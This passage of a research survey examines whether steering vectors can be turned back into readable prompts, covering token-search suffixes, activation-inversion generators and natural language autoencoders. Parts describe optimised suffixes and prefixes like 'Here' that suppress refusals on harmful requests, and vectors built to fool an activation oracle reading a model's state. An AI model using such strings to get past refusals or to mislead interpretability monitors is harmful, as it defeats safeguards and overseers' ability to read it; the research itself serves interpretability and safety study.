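The obvious candidate for a readable inverse is "Please answer in German". Akar used this phrase only as a starting point for the search, in place of the row of x's, and scored the suffixes after 250 steps:

| Starting string | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row of x's | 86.7% | 100.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| "Please answer in German" | 86.7% | 100.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% |

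Starting the search from a readable phrase made no real difference, and two of the models did slightly worse with it. Akar concludes that the search doesn't preserve coherence between tokens. That is very likely true, but the table shows only how often the models answered in German, and those rates would look the same if the search had kept the phrase intact.

The score of the phrase before the search changed it is missing, but Gurgurov and colleagues provide a rough substitute. They tested 90 questions in nine languages, comparing the
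instruction "Respond in German.", added after each question where Akar puts the suffix, with a difference-of-means vector applied at constant strength in every layer. Their score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of replies in German with a language model's judgement of whether each reply answers the question.

| | "Respond in German." | Constant steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 100.0 | 98.3 |
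| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.1 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7 | 87.9 |
| Average of nine models | 96.6 | 94.7 |

The wording, the questions and the measure all differ from Akar's, and on Llama-3.1-8B a plain instruction worked less well than a vector. But on Gemma-2-2B, the three-word instruction got a perfect score. If Akar's phrase works about as well there, the search started from a prompt that almost always succeeds and ended with suffixes that succeed 86.7% of the time. It would have matched the steered activations more closely but made the model answer in German less often, which is the behaviour the vector was meant to produce.

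The second missing number is the loss of the plain phrase "Please answer in German". We expect a search that starts from a good solution to stay near it unless something else has a lower loss. If the phrase has a high loss, matching these activations is the wrong way to look for a readable instruction, however good the search is. If its loss is low, the problem is the search. Computing both numbers would have taken one run of the model per question, with no optimisation.

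Some indirect evidence suggests that the loss would be high. Gurgurov and colleagues measured how far activations extend along the steering vector while a model writes its reply. On average, this projection differed from that of a model following a written instruction by 11.9 without any intervention and by 12.5 with constant steering. The steered model was no closer to the instructed one along the vector itself, perhaps because the constant vector overshoots. These averages cover many behaviours as well as languages, and the steering acted on every layer, so the result may not carry over to a German vector applied at a few filler tokens.

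The way Akar built the vector may add to the mismatch. The positive examples had German questions as well as German answers, so the vector could partly represent the fact that the user is writing in German, which an instruction to answer an English question in German wouldn't reproduce. Akar also built a version from English questions with German or English answers. The suffixes for it produced German at about the same rate as those for the original vector: 53.3% for both on Gemma, and 83.3% instead of 80.0% on Qwen3-1.7B, all at α = 1. These results don't show whether the plain phrase would have matched one version better than the other.

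On Gemma, the vector produced German for 90.0% of the 30 questions, and the suffix that GPT-5.5 had rewritten halfway did so for 96.7%. This doesn't quite fit Akar's claim that a suffix can't succeed more often than the vector it imitates. The difference is only two questions, but there is no reason for a strict cap, because words in the suffix, such as "in German", can have effects that the target activations don't contain.

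### Beyond German

Nobody appears to have repeated the German experiments. The only other vector in the thesis acts on refusals. For that vector, the suffixes matched its effect less well and rewriting helped less.

The closest work on other behaviours is by Saini and colleagues, who searched for prompts that reduce unwanted traits. Besides sycophancy, they tested hallucination and "myopic reward", a preference for quick gains over larger later ones. Unlike Akar, they included an instruction written by a person. The table gives the share of questions on which the model preferred the unwanted answer, so lower is better.

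| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Myopic reward** | | | |
| No intervention | 54.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| Steering vector | 47.5% | 47.5% | 51.5% |
| Written instruction | 52.0% | 46.0% | 38.0% |
| Prompt found with the vector | 38.5% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| **Hallucination** | | | |
| No intervention | 51.5% | 45.0% | 58.0% |
| Steering vector | 50.7% | 37.0% | 57.3% |
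| Written instruction | 50.7% | 34.8% | 55.1% |
| Prompt found with the vector | 45.1% | 41.5% | 51.2% |

The written instruction did at least as well as the steering vector in five of the six cases. For these traits too, a person who knows what the vector is for can usually write a sentence that works as well. The optimised prompts beat the written instruction in five cases, but they make little sense to a reader. The one against hallucination begins "Ikea Good Donation", and the one against short-sighted choices in Llama begins "Transition B to". The latter may work partly through the answer labels, as some of the sycophancy prompts did.

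For some traits, a written instruction is weaker than the constant vector. In the nine models that Gurgurov and colleagues tested, asking for an informal, conversational reply scored 41.5 on average, against 48.1 for the vector. Asking for a humorous reply scored 83.9, against 61.5 for the vector. An informality vector would be a more demanding test of ActGCG than the German vector, because the obvious instruction for informality leaves room for improvement.

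De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger set of concepts in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*. They trained a model to write text that activates a given direction. Given eight such texts per vector, a language model picked the right concept from ten options for 95.8% of 334 difference-of-means vectors. However, the texts are examples of the concept, and recognising a concept from examples is easier than finding a prompt that steers a model towards it.

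## Models trained to write text for an activation

A token search starts from scratch for every vector. The generator that De Schamphelaere and colleagues used on steering vectors needs a long training run first, but can then write a text for any vector. In their comparison, Greedy Coordinate Gradient took 82 times as much computing time per vector as writing 64 texts with the generator, and EPO took 280 times as much. Vec2text is a similar generator for text embeddings.

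Several groups have trained models to write text for a language model's activations. Some of these models write example texts, which researchers check by running the original model on them. Others write descriptions, which a second trained model reads. Researchers have not tested the descriptions on the original model, which is the one we would want to prompt.

### Texts with similar activations

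Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, assume that if two texts have nearly the same activation, the later layers process them almost identically. They therefore take an activation's meaning to be whatever the texts with similar activations have in common. For example, if "Mary is a doctor" and "Alice is a doctor" have activations similar to that of "John is a doctor", but "John hates apples" doesn't, the activation for "John is a doctor" probably represents the profession and not the name.

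They express this as a probability distribution over texts:

P(x; ẑ) ∝ k(d(z(x), ẑ) / ε)

Here ẑ is the target activation, z(x) is the activation that text x produces, and d is the distance between the two. The function k turns distances into weights, for example k(u) = exp(−u²). The parameter ε sets how close z(x) has to be to ẑ. With ε = 0.1, a text at a distance of 0.05 gets a weight of exp(−0.25), or about 0.78. A text at 0.3 gets exp(−9), about 0.0001, so it practically never appears.

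Random texts almost never have activations close to a given target, so Luo and colleagues trained a generator to produce texts that do. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on the kind of text they wanted to study, froze it, and added layers that feed the target activation into it. They trained these layers on pairs of a text and its activation, with random noise added to the activation. Without the noise, the generator memorised the text for each activation and would have returned only that text. A noisy activation could have come from any of several texts with similar activations, so the generator learns to produce all of them.

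People then look at the samples, guess what feature they share, and write a rule that labels each text by that feature, such as profession. The feature consistency rate is the share of samples with the same label as the original text, averaged over many targets. For a single text about a doctor named John, the rate is 90% for profession if nine in ten samples are about doctors, and 20% for name if two in ten are about John.

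One test used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had used other methods to link all five of the attention heads that represented this name most consistently to it. On average, 3.5% of the generated texts fell outside the allowed distance, compared with 10.2% for *InversionView* (2024), an earlier method previously applied only to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

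Task vectors are activations taken from a prompt with a few worked examples. If researchers insert one into a run without examples, the model performs the same task, such as translating a word into French. This only works in a few middle layers. In Gemma-2-2B, Luo and colleagues found that the attention layers start to add information about the task around layer 13 and about the particular word to translate around layer 16. Between these layers, the activation represents the task without a specific word, so an instruction may be easier to read from a vector taken there.

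The 2025 version of *InverseScope* handles only texts of a few dozen tokens and needs a new training run for each kind of text. The 2026 conference version reports results on models of up to 14 billion parameters and on inputs unlike the training texts.

To use this on a steering vector, we would give the generator a steered activation, h + αv, and compare its samples with those for h. The samples might not differ much, since Mishra and colleagues found that steered activations usually stay closest to the query's original tokens. Both sets could be rewordings of the query. If no text comes within the allowed distance, the original model would reject every sample, so we would find out.

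### Rewarding a text for its activation in the original model

De Schamphelaere's group used the original model during training as well. Their generator is a copy of Qwen3.6-27B that receives a direction v at a placeholder token. It first learned from pairs of directions and texts. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. The reward for a text x is

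s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

where hₜ(x) is the original model's activation at token t. This needs no human labels, and anyone can check a text by running the model on it.

On activations from ordinary web text, the best of 64 generated texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with the target, after subtracting the average activation from both. The best passage in 10 million tokens of text reached only 0.60. An independent model assigned slightly higher probability to the generated texts than to the original passages, so the generated texts are fluent.

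Text that activates a vector can differ from the text that the vector makes a model write, as the wealth-seeking example showed. De Schamphelaere and colleagues provide some evidence on this using small add-ons to the model's weights, each of which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream when it detects a trigger. One add-on made the model write "rage, hate, destroy" after the word "Norway". For 32 add-ons with trigger words like this, 85% of the texts generated from the added vector contained at least one of the words that the vector makes the model write. They tried both signs of each vector and counted the better one, which somewhat inflates the percentage.

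These add-ons are an easy case because the effect is a handful of words, and a text containing those words naturally activates the vector. The German vector is harder because the reward compares v with the text's whole activation, whereas an inverse prompt has to shift a query's activation by αv. A passage of ordinary German might earn a high reward, but the instruction "answer in German" might not.

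### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use a description in English as the compressed version. Their method has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

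- The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding, inside a fixed prompt that asks for a description.
- The reconstructor reads the description and produces a vector ĥ. It has only the layers up to the one that h came from, followed by a learned linear map with a constant added.

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between h and ĥ. The reconstructor learns to reduce this error through ordinary regression. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

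Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to length one. For two vectors a and b of length one, the squared distance depends only on the angle between them:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b = 2(1 − cos(a, b))

For example, if a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and the formula gives 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Computing the squared distance directly also gives 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. The error is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 2 for vectors at right angles and 4 for opposite vectors.

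Scaling also discards the vector's length, so 0.5v and 5v become the same vector. If we give the verbalizer a steering vector by itself, the description can't depend on the steering strength. The strength matters only if we add the steering vector to an activation before scaling, because it then affects the direction of the sum.

A description can get a high reward without being true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both parts on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model might be thinking about at the end of a text. A penalty then kept the verbalizer close to that style. Their finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, where 0% is no better than always guessing the average activation.

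They also tested whether the two parts had learned to encode information in the descriptions beyond their ordinary meaning. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the explained variance only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning.

The descriptions helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

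However, individual claims in the descriptions are often false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends looking for themes instead of relying on single claims, and confirming findings by other methods.

### A good description need not be a good prompt

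An inverse prompt has to bring the original model into the target state. A low reconstruction error shows only that the reconstructor can turn the description into the right vector. After training, the reconstructor has different weights from the original model. It also reads the description inside a special prompt and passes its last activation through a learned map. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that it needs this map because reading a description produces a different activation from the one it describes.

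Suppose the target activation comes from the middle of a formal German letter, and the description is "formal German correspondence, next word likely a verb". The reconstructor might rebuild the activation almost perfectly from this description. But if we put the same words before a question about Messi, the original model might answer in English or ask which letter we mean. Vec2text avoids this problem because it runs every guess through the original embedding model.

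Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steer with descriptions by converting them to vectors with the reconstructor. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", normally ending the second line with "rabbit". They took the description of the activation at the line break and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and added the scaled difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house".

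This turns an edited description into a steering vector, the reverse of what we want. Claude never saw the description as text, so the experiment didn't test how the description would work as a prompt. Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked on a smaller Claude model at a different layer. A reconstruction can therefore be good on average and still miss what matters for the next line.

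### From single activations to differences

A steering vector is a difference between activations, but these verbalizers are trained only on whole activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested how well the released autoencoders for four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters work on differences.

They started with word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They took the activations for the first three words, computed

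h(king) − h(man) + h(woman)

and checked whether the description of the result contained "queen". Across some 30,000 analogies, between 80% and 87% of the descriptions contained the right word, depending on the model. The subtracted word almost never appeared, although it is closely related to the others.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether the verbalizer could have produced "queen" just by association with "woman". They looked only at analogies where the description of the third word alone never mentioned the answer. Descriptions of the combined vector still mentioned it 77% to 82% of the time.

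These vectors are still easier to read than steering vectors. They add two activations and subtract one, so they keep whatever all activations have in common, which cancels out in a steering vector. Blasi Núñez and colleagues make the same point about their next experiment, which used pure differences.

That experiment compared each model with 20 fine-tuned versions of itself, each of which had learned to keep one secret word, such as "moon" or "flag". The verbalizer described the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the same neutral prompt. For most of the fine-tuned models, at least one description contained the secret word. The word appeared most often at tokens that come before the user's message, so nobody had to ask the model a question. Unlike the other secret words, "book" also appeared regularly in descriptions of models with other secrets.

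Broader changes were harder to detect. Three models had learned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports. An AI investigator used each method's output to work out what the training had changed, and a grader scored the answers from 1 to 5:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens, which combines vocabulary scores and steering | 3.55 |
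| Activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 2.67 |
| Asking both models a few questions, with no access to activations | 1.80 |

The autoencoder's descriptions usually began with the genre and format of a text, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned finance only briefly. Verbalizers learn to do this in training, where every activation comes from a text with a genre. This could also be a problem when they describe steering vectors.

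Further training on differences helped one of the two models much more than the other. The verbalizer received an extra reward for naming the right word and was then tested on secret words it hadn't trained on. The share of descriptions containing the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

### Tests on steering vectors

De Schamphelaere and colleagues also ran their ten-option test on text from other sources, including a natural language autoencoder. They added 119 steering vectors trained by optimisation to produce certain behaviours. The table shows how often the language model picked the right concept.

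| Texts | Difference-of-means vectors | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the generator | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Written by the autoencoder's verbalizer | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Closest passages in 10 million tokens | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Written by the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |

The generator and the verbalizer do about equally well, and both do far better than searching through existing text, even though neither had trained on steering vectors. The baseline in the last row, reading what the steered model writes, requires no special training and was just as informative for the trained vectors. To improve on this baseline, a trained reader would have to reveal something that isn't obvious from the steered text, such as a side effect that appears only on certain questions.

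In such a test, "German", "translation" and "Berlin" would probably all lead to the right choice for the German vector, but they would have very different effects as prompts.

In two other experiments, researchers read the activations of models while steering them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added vectors that represent "this is a test" to Claude's activations. On all six evaluations they tried, the descriptions of the activations then mentioned being tested in more of the transcripts. Subtracting the vectors had the opposite effect. This happened even on evaluations where Claude never wrote anything about a test.

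In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing published a broader evaluation, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Mossing also worked on the original method. In one test, they added vectors for 57 concepts to Qwen3-8B at layer 12 while it read unrelated web pages. Their verbalizer mentioned the added concept more often when it received activations from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24, even though it was trained on layer 24. The layers after 12 may have partly undone the change or turned it into something else by layer 24. A version that receives activations from 28 layers at once detected the concepts more reliably.

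They also tried to reduce false claims by adding a reward for statements that a judge could verify. After 50 rounds, the descriptions were considerably more accurate but mentioned added concepts less often. This may be because the judge checks claims against the text, which trains the verbalizer to describe the text. A concept added to the activations isn't in the text, so the judge would treat a mention of it as a mistake. An autoencoder that describes ordinary activations well may therefore be a poor choice for steered ones.

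### Restating the text or guessing from general knowledge

A verbalizer's descriptions may only repeat the text the model was reading. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compares verbalizers with a simple method that recovers the input text from the activation and then interprets that text. If this method does as well, the verbalizer may not be revealing anything about the model beyond its input.

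Natural language autoencoders sometimes quote the input text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw descriptions that quoted whole sentences. When Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbalizer the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, its longest verbatim quotation averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the normal version. A reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 64% of the variance, so a verbalizer can easily get much of the reward by quoting.

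Bazzani and Mossing have some evidence that the descriptions contain more than that. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The text does contain the clues, because a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, could work out much more from it alone. The descriptions seem to state information that is present in Qwen's activations but missing from its answers when it is asked about the text directly.

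However, the verbalizer is a complete language model, so it could have inferred these things from general knowledge and partial information in the activation. Given a vector that represents "German", it might add formality or a business letter to its description because these often appear with German in its training data. A reader would then look for side effects that the vector doesn't have.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows how much the descriptions depend on their starting point. It compares two autoencoders trained for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's normal guesses and the other from guesses that Claude had made false on purpose.

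| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after training | 70% | 68% |
| True claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false guesses rebuilt activations almost as well, although nearly everything in its descriptions was wrong. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the description is true. The reconstructions were probably good partly because even the false guesses usually included the correct last word. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which deals with the last token, explained 67% of the variance.

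The same work found that reinforcement learning removes material that doesn't help. When every starting description ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 rounds. The model and dataset in that work were small. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 made true claims much more often, even though it explained less of the variance. Its claims about themes were correct 64% of the time and its claims about details 24% of the time, which supports the advice to read for themes.

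The best evidence that the texts aren't guesswork comes from swapping the vectors. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues scored their generator's texts against a different steering vector's concept, the success rate fell to 0% for the difference-of-means vectors and 4% for the trained ones. In the secret-word experiments, most words appeared much more often in descriptions of the right model. The content clearly depends on the vector, at least for the main concept, but these controls don't test whether the additional details are right.

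### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can be good enough to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what it does. They imagine an activation described as a response to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right vector from the words alone, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without affecting the score.

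In an earlier, related test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims on a related subject hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. They conclude that the reconstructor can weakly distinguish true from false. Šekrst and Geld reply that we'd expect the same results if only closeness to the subject mattered, since true claims tend to be the closest. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the test doesn't cover claims about the model's reasoning.

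Editing a description can change what the model does, which looks like better evidence that the description is accurate. In one case, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered Claude with the difference between the two versions, and Claude gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the description captures what Claude believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the internal state influences the choice, but say it could equally represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

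Bazzani and Mossing's results fit this criticism. Their autoencoders kept improving at reconstruction over 500 rounds of training, but after the first 100, the descriptions became less useful for identifying how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem or when a book was written. In another test, Qwen answered a multiple-choice question wrongly after seeing a misleading hint, and a judge had to decide from the description whether the hint had caused the error. Neither longer training nor any of Bazzani and Mossing's improvements helped much. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. That would make inversion harder, because proposing an inverse prompt requires predicting what the model would do with it.

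The criterion is part of the problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers validate released autoencoders with the same quantity they used to train them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also scores descriptions with an independent reconstructor, which would expose any code shared only by the original describer and reconstructor. But even an independent reconstructor tests only whether a description identifies the activation.

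This objection is easier to deal with for steering vectors than for claims about a model's beliefs, such as what Claude believes about a test, because we can't observe beliefs but can add a vector and see what changes. If a vector is described as making answers formal as well as German, we can count formal answers with and without it. The reconstruction score can't confirm the description, but that doesn't matter because we can treat the description as a hypothesis and test it this way.

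### Vectors that fool the reader

A reader model can also give a convincing but wrong description of a vector's effect. *Dreaming Vectors*, a short research project, tested this on an activation oracle for Gemma 2 9B. The oracle answered questions such as "What group of animals is the model thinking about?" The project used gradient descent to adjust a vector until the oracle gave "Bird" a probability above 99%.

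Adding the resulting vector to Gemma's activations changed the model's list of five animals from an elephant, a giraffe and so on to a sparrow, a robin, a blue jay, a cardinal and a wren, so the oracle was right about this vector. A second search also minimized the vector's effect on Gemma's last layer. It found a vector that worked just as well on the oracle, but adding it to Gemma produced a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. At more than three times the strength, Gemma became incoherent but still didn't mention a bird.

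The result held up in three attempts, but it worked reliably only for birds. Unlike a natural language autoencoder, the oracle answers a leading question and has no reconstructor. With an autoencoder, we could compare the fooling vector with the one rebuilt from a description such as "birds", and a large difference in direction would be a warning sign.

Difference-of-means vectors come from real activations, and nobody optimises them to make a verbalizer describe them wrongly, so this kind of failure is probably rarer with them. The risk is greater if we use the verbalizer's output as the target of a search, for example to find a prompt whose activations it describes as "answering in German". The search could find a prompt that gets this description but leaves the model answering in English.

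## What it shows when only unreadable strings work

Models trained to write text for activations produce readable sentences, but researchers have rarely tried those sentences as prompts. Token search finds strings that change a model's behaviour in the intended way, though most of them are gibberish. When a search finds only gibberish for a steering vector, we usually can't conclude that no sentence could express what the vector does, because most of these searches weren't designed to find one.

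### The cases side by side

| Case | Target | What had to match | Pressure towards readable text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text | Embedding of a real text | The whole vector | A language model writes the guesses | Exact recovery of up to 92% of 32-token texts |
| SipIt | Activations of a real prompt | Every token's activation | None | Exact recovery |
| Misleading soft prompts | Correct answers on a task | Output | A pull towards a chosen text | Readable nearest words that name the wrong task |
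| Evil twins | Answers to a readable prompt | Output | Mostly none | Mostly gibberish |
| EPO | A feature or a random direction | Projection onto the direction | Fluency penalty | Fluent text, even for random directions |
| Prompts against sycophancy | A difference-of-means vector | Projection onto the vector | Fluency penalty | A larger effect than the vector's, mostly from incoherent text |
| SipIt on steered states | Activations plus αv | Every token's activation | None | No match |
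| German suffixes | Activations plus αv | A few tokens at four layers | None, or one rewrite | German replies, probably from unreadable strings |
| Natural language autoencoders | A single activation | The vector rebuilt from a description | Training on readable summaries | Readable descriptions, partly false and untested as prompts |

Exact recovery happened only where the target came from a text. But a readable source doesn't guarantee a readable result, because the evil twins were all unreadable even though their sources were readable.

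The table also has a gap, because no experiment has required text to both stay readable throughout the search and closely match the full steered activations. The German search had no term for readability, and the sycophancy search matched only a projection. The gibberish they produced is therefore weak evidence about whether a readable inverse exists.

### Why the proof and the German result are both right

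Mishra and colleagues prove that no prompt exactly reproduces a steered state. Akar concludes in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* that "a steering vector's behaviour is reachable from the input". Both can be true because Akar's German suffixes only had to come close to the target, and Akar counted any German reply as a success.

A rough calculation suggests how closely a suffix can match its target. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, so a target covering five filler tokens and four layers has 46,080. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens, or about 2³³², which is enough to choose the signs of 332 independent numbers. The numbers in a real target depend on each other, which makes the task easier, but we still shouldn't expect a short suffix to match all of them closely.

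The theorem applies to each token separately, so it still holds when the search matches only the filler tokens. Matching only those tokens does make an approximate match easier. If the search also had to match a 40-token question, it would have nine times as many numbers to fit.

Much of the target may also have no effect on the output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that different steering vectors can produce the same outputs. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in an activation change the output. If Jv₀ = 0, v and v + v₀ have the same effect as long as this linear approximation holds.

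Suppose the added vector has length 10 and is made up of a part of length 6 that affects the output and a part of length 8, at right angles to the first, that doesn't (6² + 8² = 10²). A prompt that reproduces only the first part has the vector's full effect on the output, but its activation is still 8 away from the target, hardly closer than the 10 for an empty prompt. A search that minimises this distance would mostly be matching the part that doesn't affect the output.

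The refusal experiments in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* illustrate how loosely distance and behaviour are connected. The mismatch with the target fell in much the same way as in the German experiments, but the behaviour was much harder to reproduce. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B on 22 harmful requests at α = 1:

| | Reply contains no refusal phrase | Classifier judges the reply harmful |
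|---|---|---|
| Vector added at the filler tokens | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| Suffix found by the search | 90.9% | 27.3% |

The suffixes were slightly better than the vector at preventing phrases like "I cannot help with that", but only about half as good at producing the requested content. Whether they count as behavioural inverses depends on which of these two measures we use.

### Four explanations for an unreadable result

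The search may have missed a readable prompt. If so, a sentence a person could write should do about as well on the search's own loss, and a longer search or a different starting point should find better strings. The evil twins are the clearest example of a missed readable prompt. The refusal experiments suggest that the search stopped too early. When Akar doubled the number of steps to 500, the share of harmful replies rose from 27.3% to 31.8% on Gemma and from 40.9% to 54.5% on Qwen3-1.7B.

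With only 22 requests, those gains amount to one request and three. A larger gap appeared on Gemma when Akar optimised one shared suffix for 22 requests. It worked on 45.5% of them, while suffixes optimised separately for each request worked on only 27.3%. Either the separate searches missed better strings, or a closer match doesn't mean more of the behaviour. Any strings the searches missed may also be unreadable, but a search with this much room for improvement can't show that no readable prompt exists.

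The string may also produce the behaviour in a different way from the steering vector. We would then expect similar outputs from clearly different activations, as with the worked examples that switched off refusals in Llama. In a simpler case, Mishra and colleagues made models start their answers with "Here", which is hard to continue with a refusal. Llama-3.2-1B avoided refusal phrases on 16.1% of harmful requests without intervention, on 96.0% with "Here" and on 98.0% with the steering vector.

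"Here" is readable, but it doesn't describe the vector. "Here" also never worked on a version of Llama-3-8B that its developers had trained to resist manipulation of its activations, while steering that model worked on 91.0% of requests. If a gibberish string works like "Here" does, we would learn about a weakness of the model by deciphering it, and very little about the vector.

Another possibility is that the vector mixes several effects. We would then expect different sentences to match different parts of it, with no simple sentence matching the whole. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, took difference-of-means vectors apart to look for such mixtures:

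1. They recorded activations on two contrasting sets of texts, paired each activation from one set with the most similar one from the other, and subtracted.
2. They trained a small sparse autoencoder to rebuild each difference from a dictionary of 16 directions, using about four at a time.
3. They steered the model with each direction separately and had a language model describe what changed.

They built one vector by contrasting medical research questions with general instructions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it split into parts for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and diseases. To measure how consistent a vector's effect is, they used it to steer the model on 128 instructions, had a language model name the main concept that steering added to each answer, and compared the names using text embeddings. The average similarity was 0.14 to 0.21 for the whole medical vectors and 0.33 to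 0.46 for their parts.

A vector for unsafe answers gave similar results, except at one layer of Qwen, where the whole vector was more consistent (0.50) than its parts were on average (0.44) because it was mostly about cyberattacks. Hiramatsu and colleagues also discarded directions that were hard to interpret, and found that this filtering explains part of the improvement. The medical contrast is also very broad, so it isn't surprising that its vector is a mixture. A vector built from the same text in German and English should be less mixed.

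Some parts of a vector can even work against each other. The vectors for unsafe answers contained directions that made the model call the request illegal or leave out the details. Hiramatsu and colleagues removed such a direction r from the vector v, with both scaled to length one:

v′ = v − (v · r) r

At the layer of Qwen where this worked best, the average score for harmful answers (from 0 to 1) was 0.018 without steering, 0.057 with v and 0.352 with v′. In the other three settings, the score never rose above 0.084. A faithful prompt for the original vector would have to ask for harmful content and also tell the model to withhold it. A search for such a prompt could easily return something incoherent.

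High steering strength can cause a similar problem by pushing activations outside their usual range. Prompts should therefore imitate the vector well at low strength and worse at high strength, even where the vector still works. The refusal experiments fit this prediction. On Gemma, the vector produced harmful replies equally often at α = 1 and α = 1.5, but Akar found that the suffixes got worse above α = 1.

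Finally, the target may have no good short description. If so, no written sentence should come close to matching it, longer texts should keep improving the match, and splitting the vector shouldn't produce parts that are easier to name. The best support so far comes from the soft prompt for mathematics, where a sensible instruction reproduced almost none of the effect, but a soft prompt isn't a steering vector.

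The evidence on length suggests otherwise, at least for simple targets. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that strings of fewer than 10 tokens usually couldn't reproduce a given continuation, but longer strings only added useless tokens. The German suffixes also gained little beyond 20 tokens. However, longer strings are harder to search, so these results don't rule out a good 200-word description.

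### Tests that separate the explanations

The easiest test is to write a few dozen candidate sentences and score them, along with an empty prompt, using the same loss as the search. If a sentence scores as well as the gibberish, the search missed it. If every sentence scores badly, the next step is to find out whether the problem lies in the search or the target.

For that we can start from an instruction we know, such as "answer in German", and make the target harder in stages:

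1. Use the activations that the instruction itself produces on each question. The instruction then has a loss of exactly zero, so if the search returns gibberish, the fault lies with the search.
2. Average the instruction's effect over many questions and add the resulting vector. If the instruction now scores badly, averaging has removed something that the instruction does on individual questions.
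3. Build the vector from contrasting texts that don't contain the instruction, as Akar did. If the instruction fits only at the earlier stages, the contrasting texts have probably brought in something else.

A random vector of the same length as the steering vector gives a baseline for the search. If the search comes equally close to random targets, a low loss isn't evidence of anything specific to the steering vector. The sycophancy study used random directions as a control, but *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* did not. A stricter control would be to shuffle the labels on the contrasting texts before averaging, then scale the result to the original length. Like the steering vector, the result would come from real activations, so it should be easier to imitate than a random vector.

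We can delete the string's tokens one at a time and measure both the behaviour and the loss after each deletion. If deleting one token removes most of the behaviour but hardly changes the loss, the string produces the behaviour in some way other than by imitating the vector.

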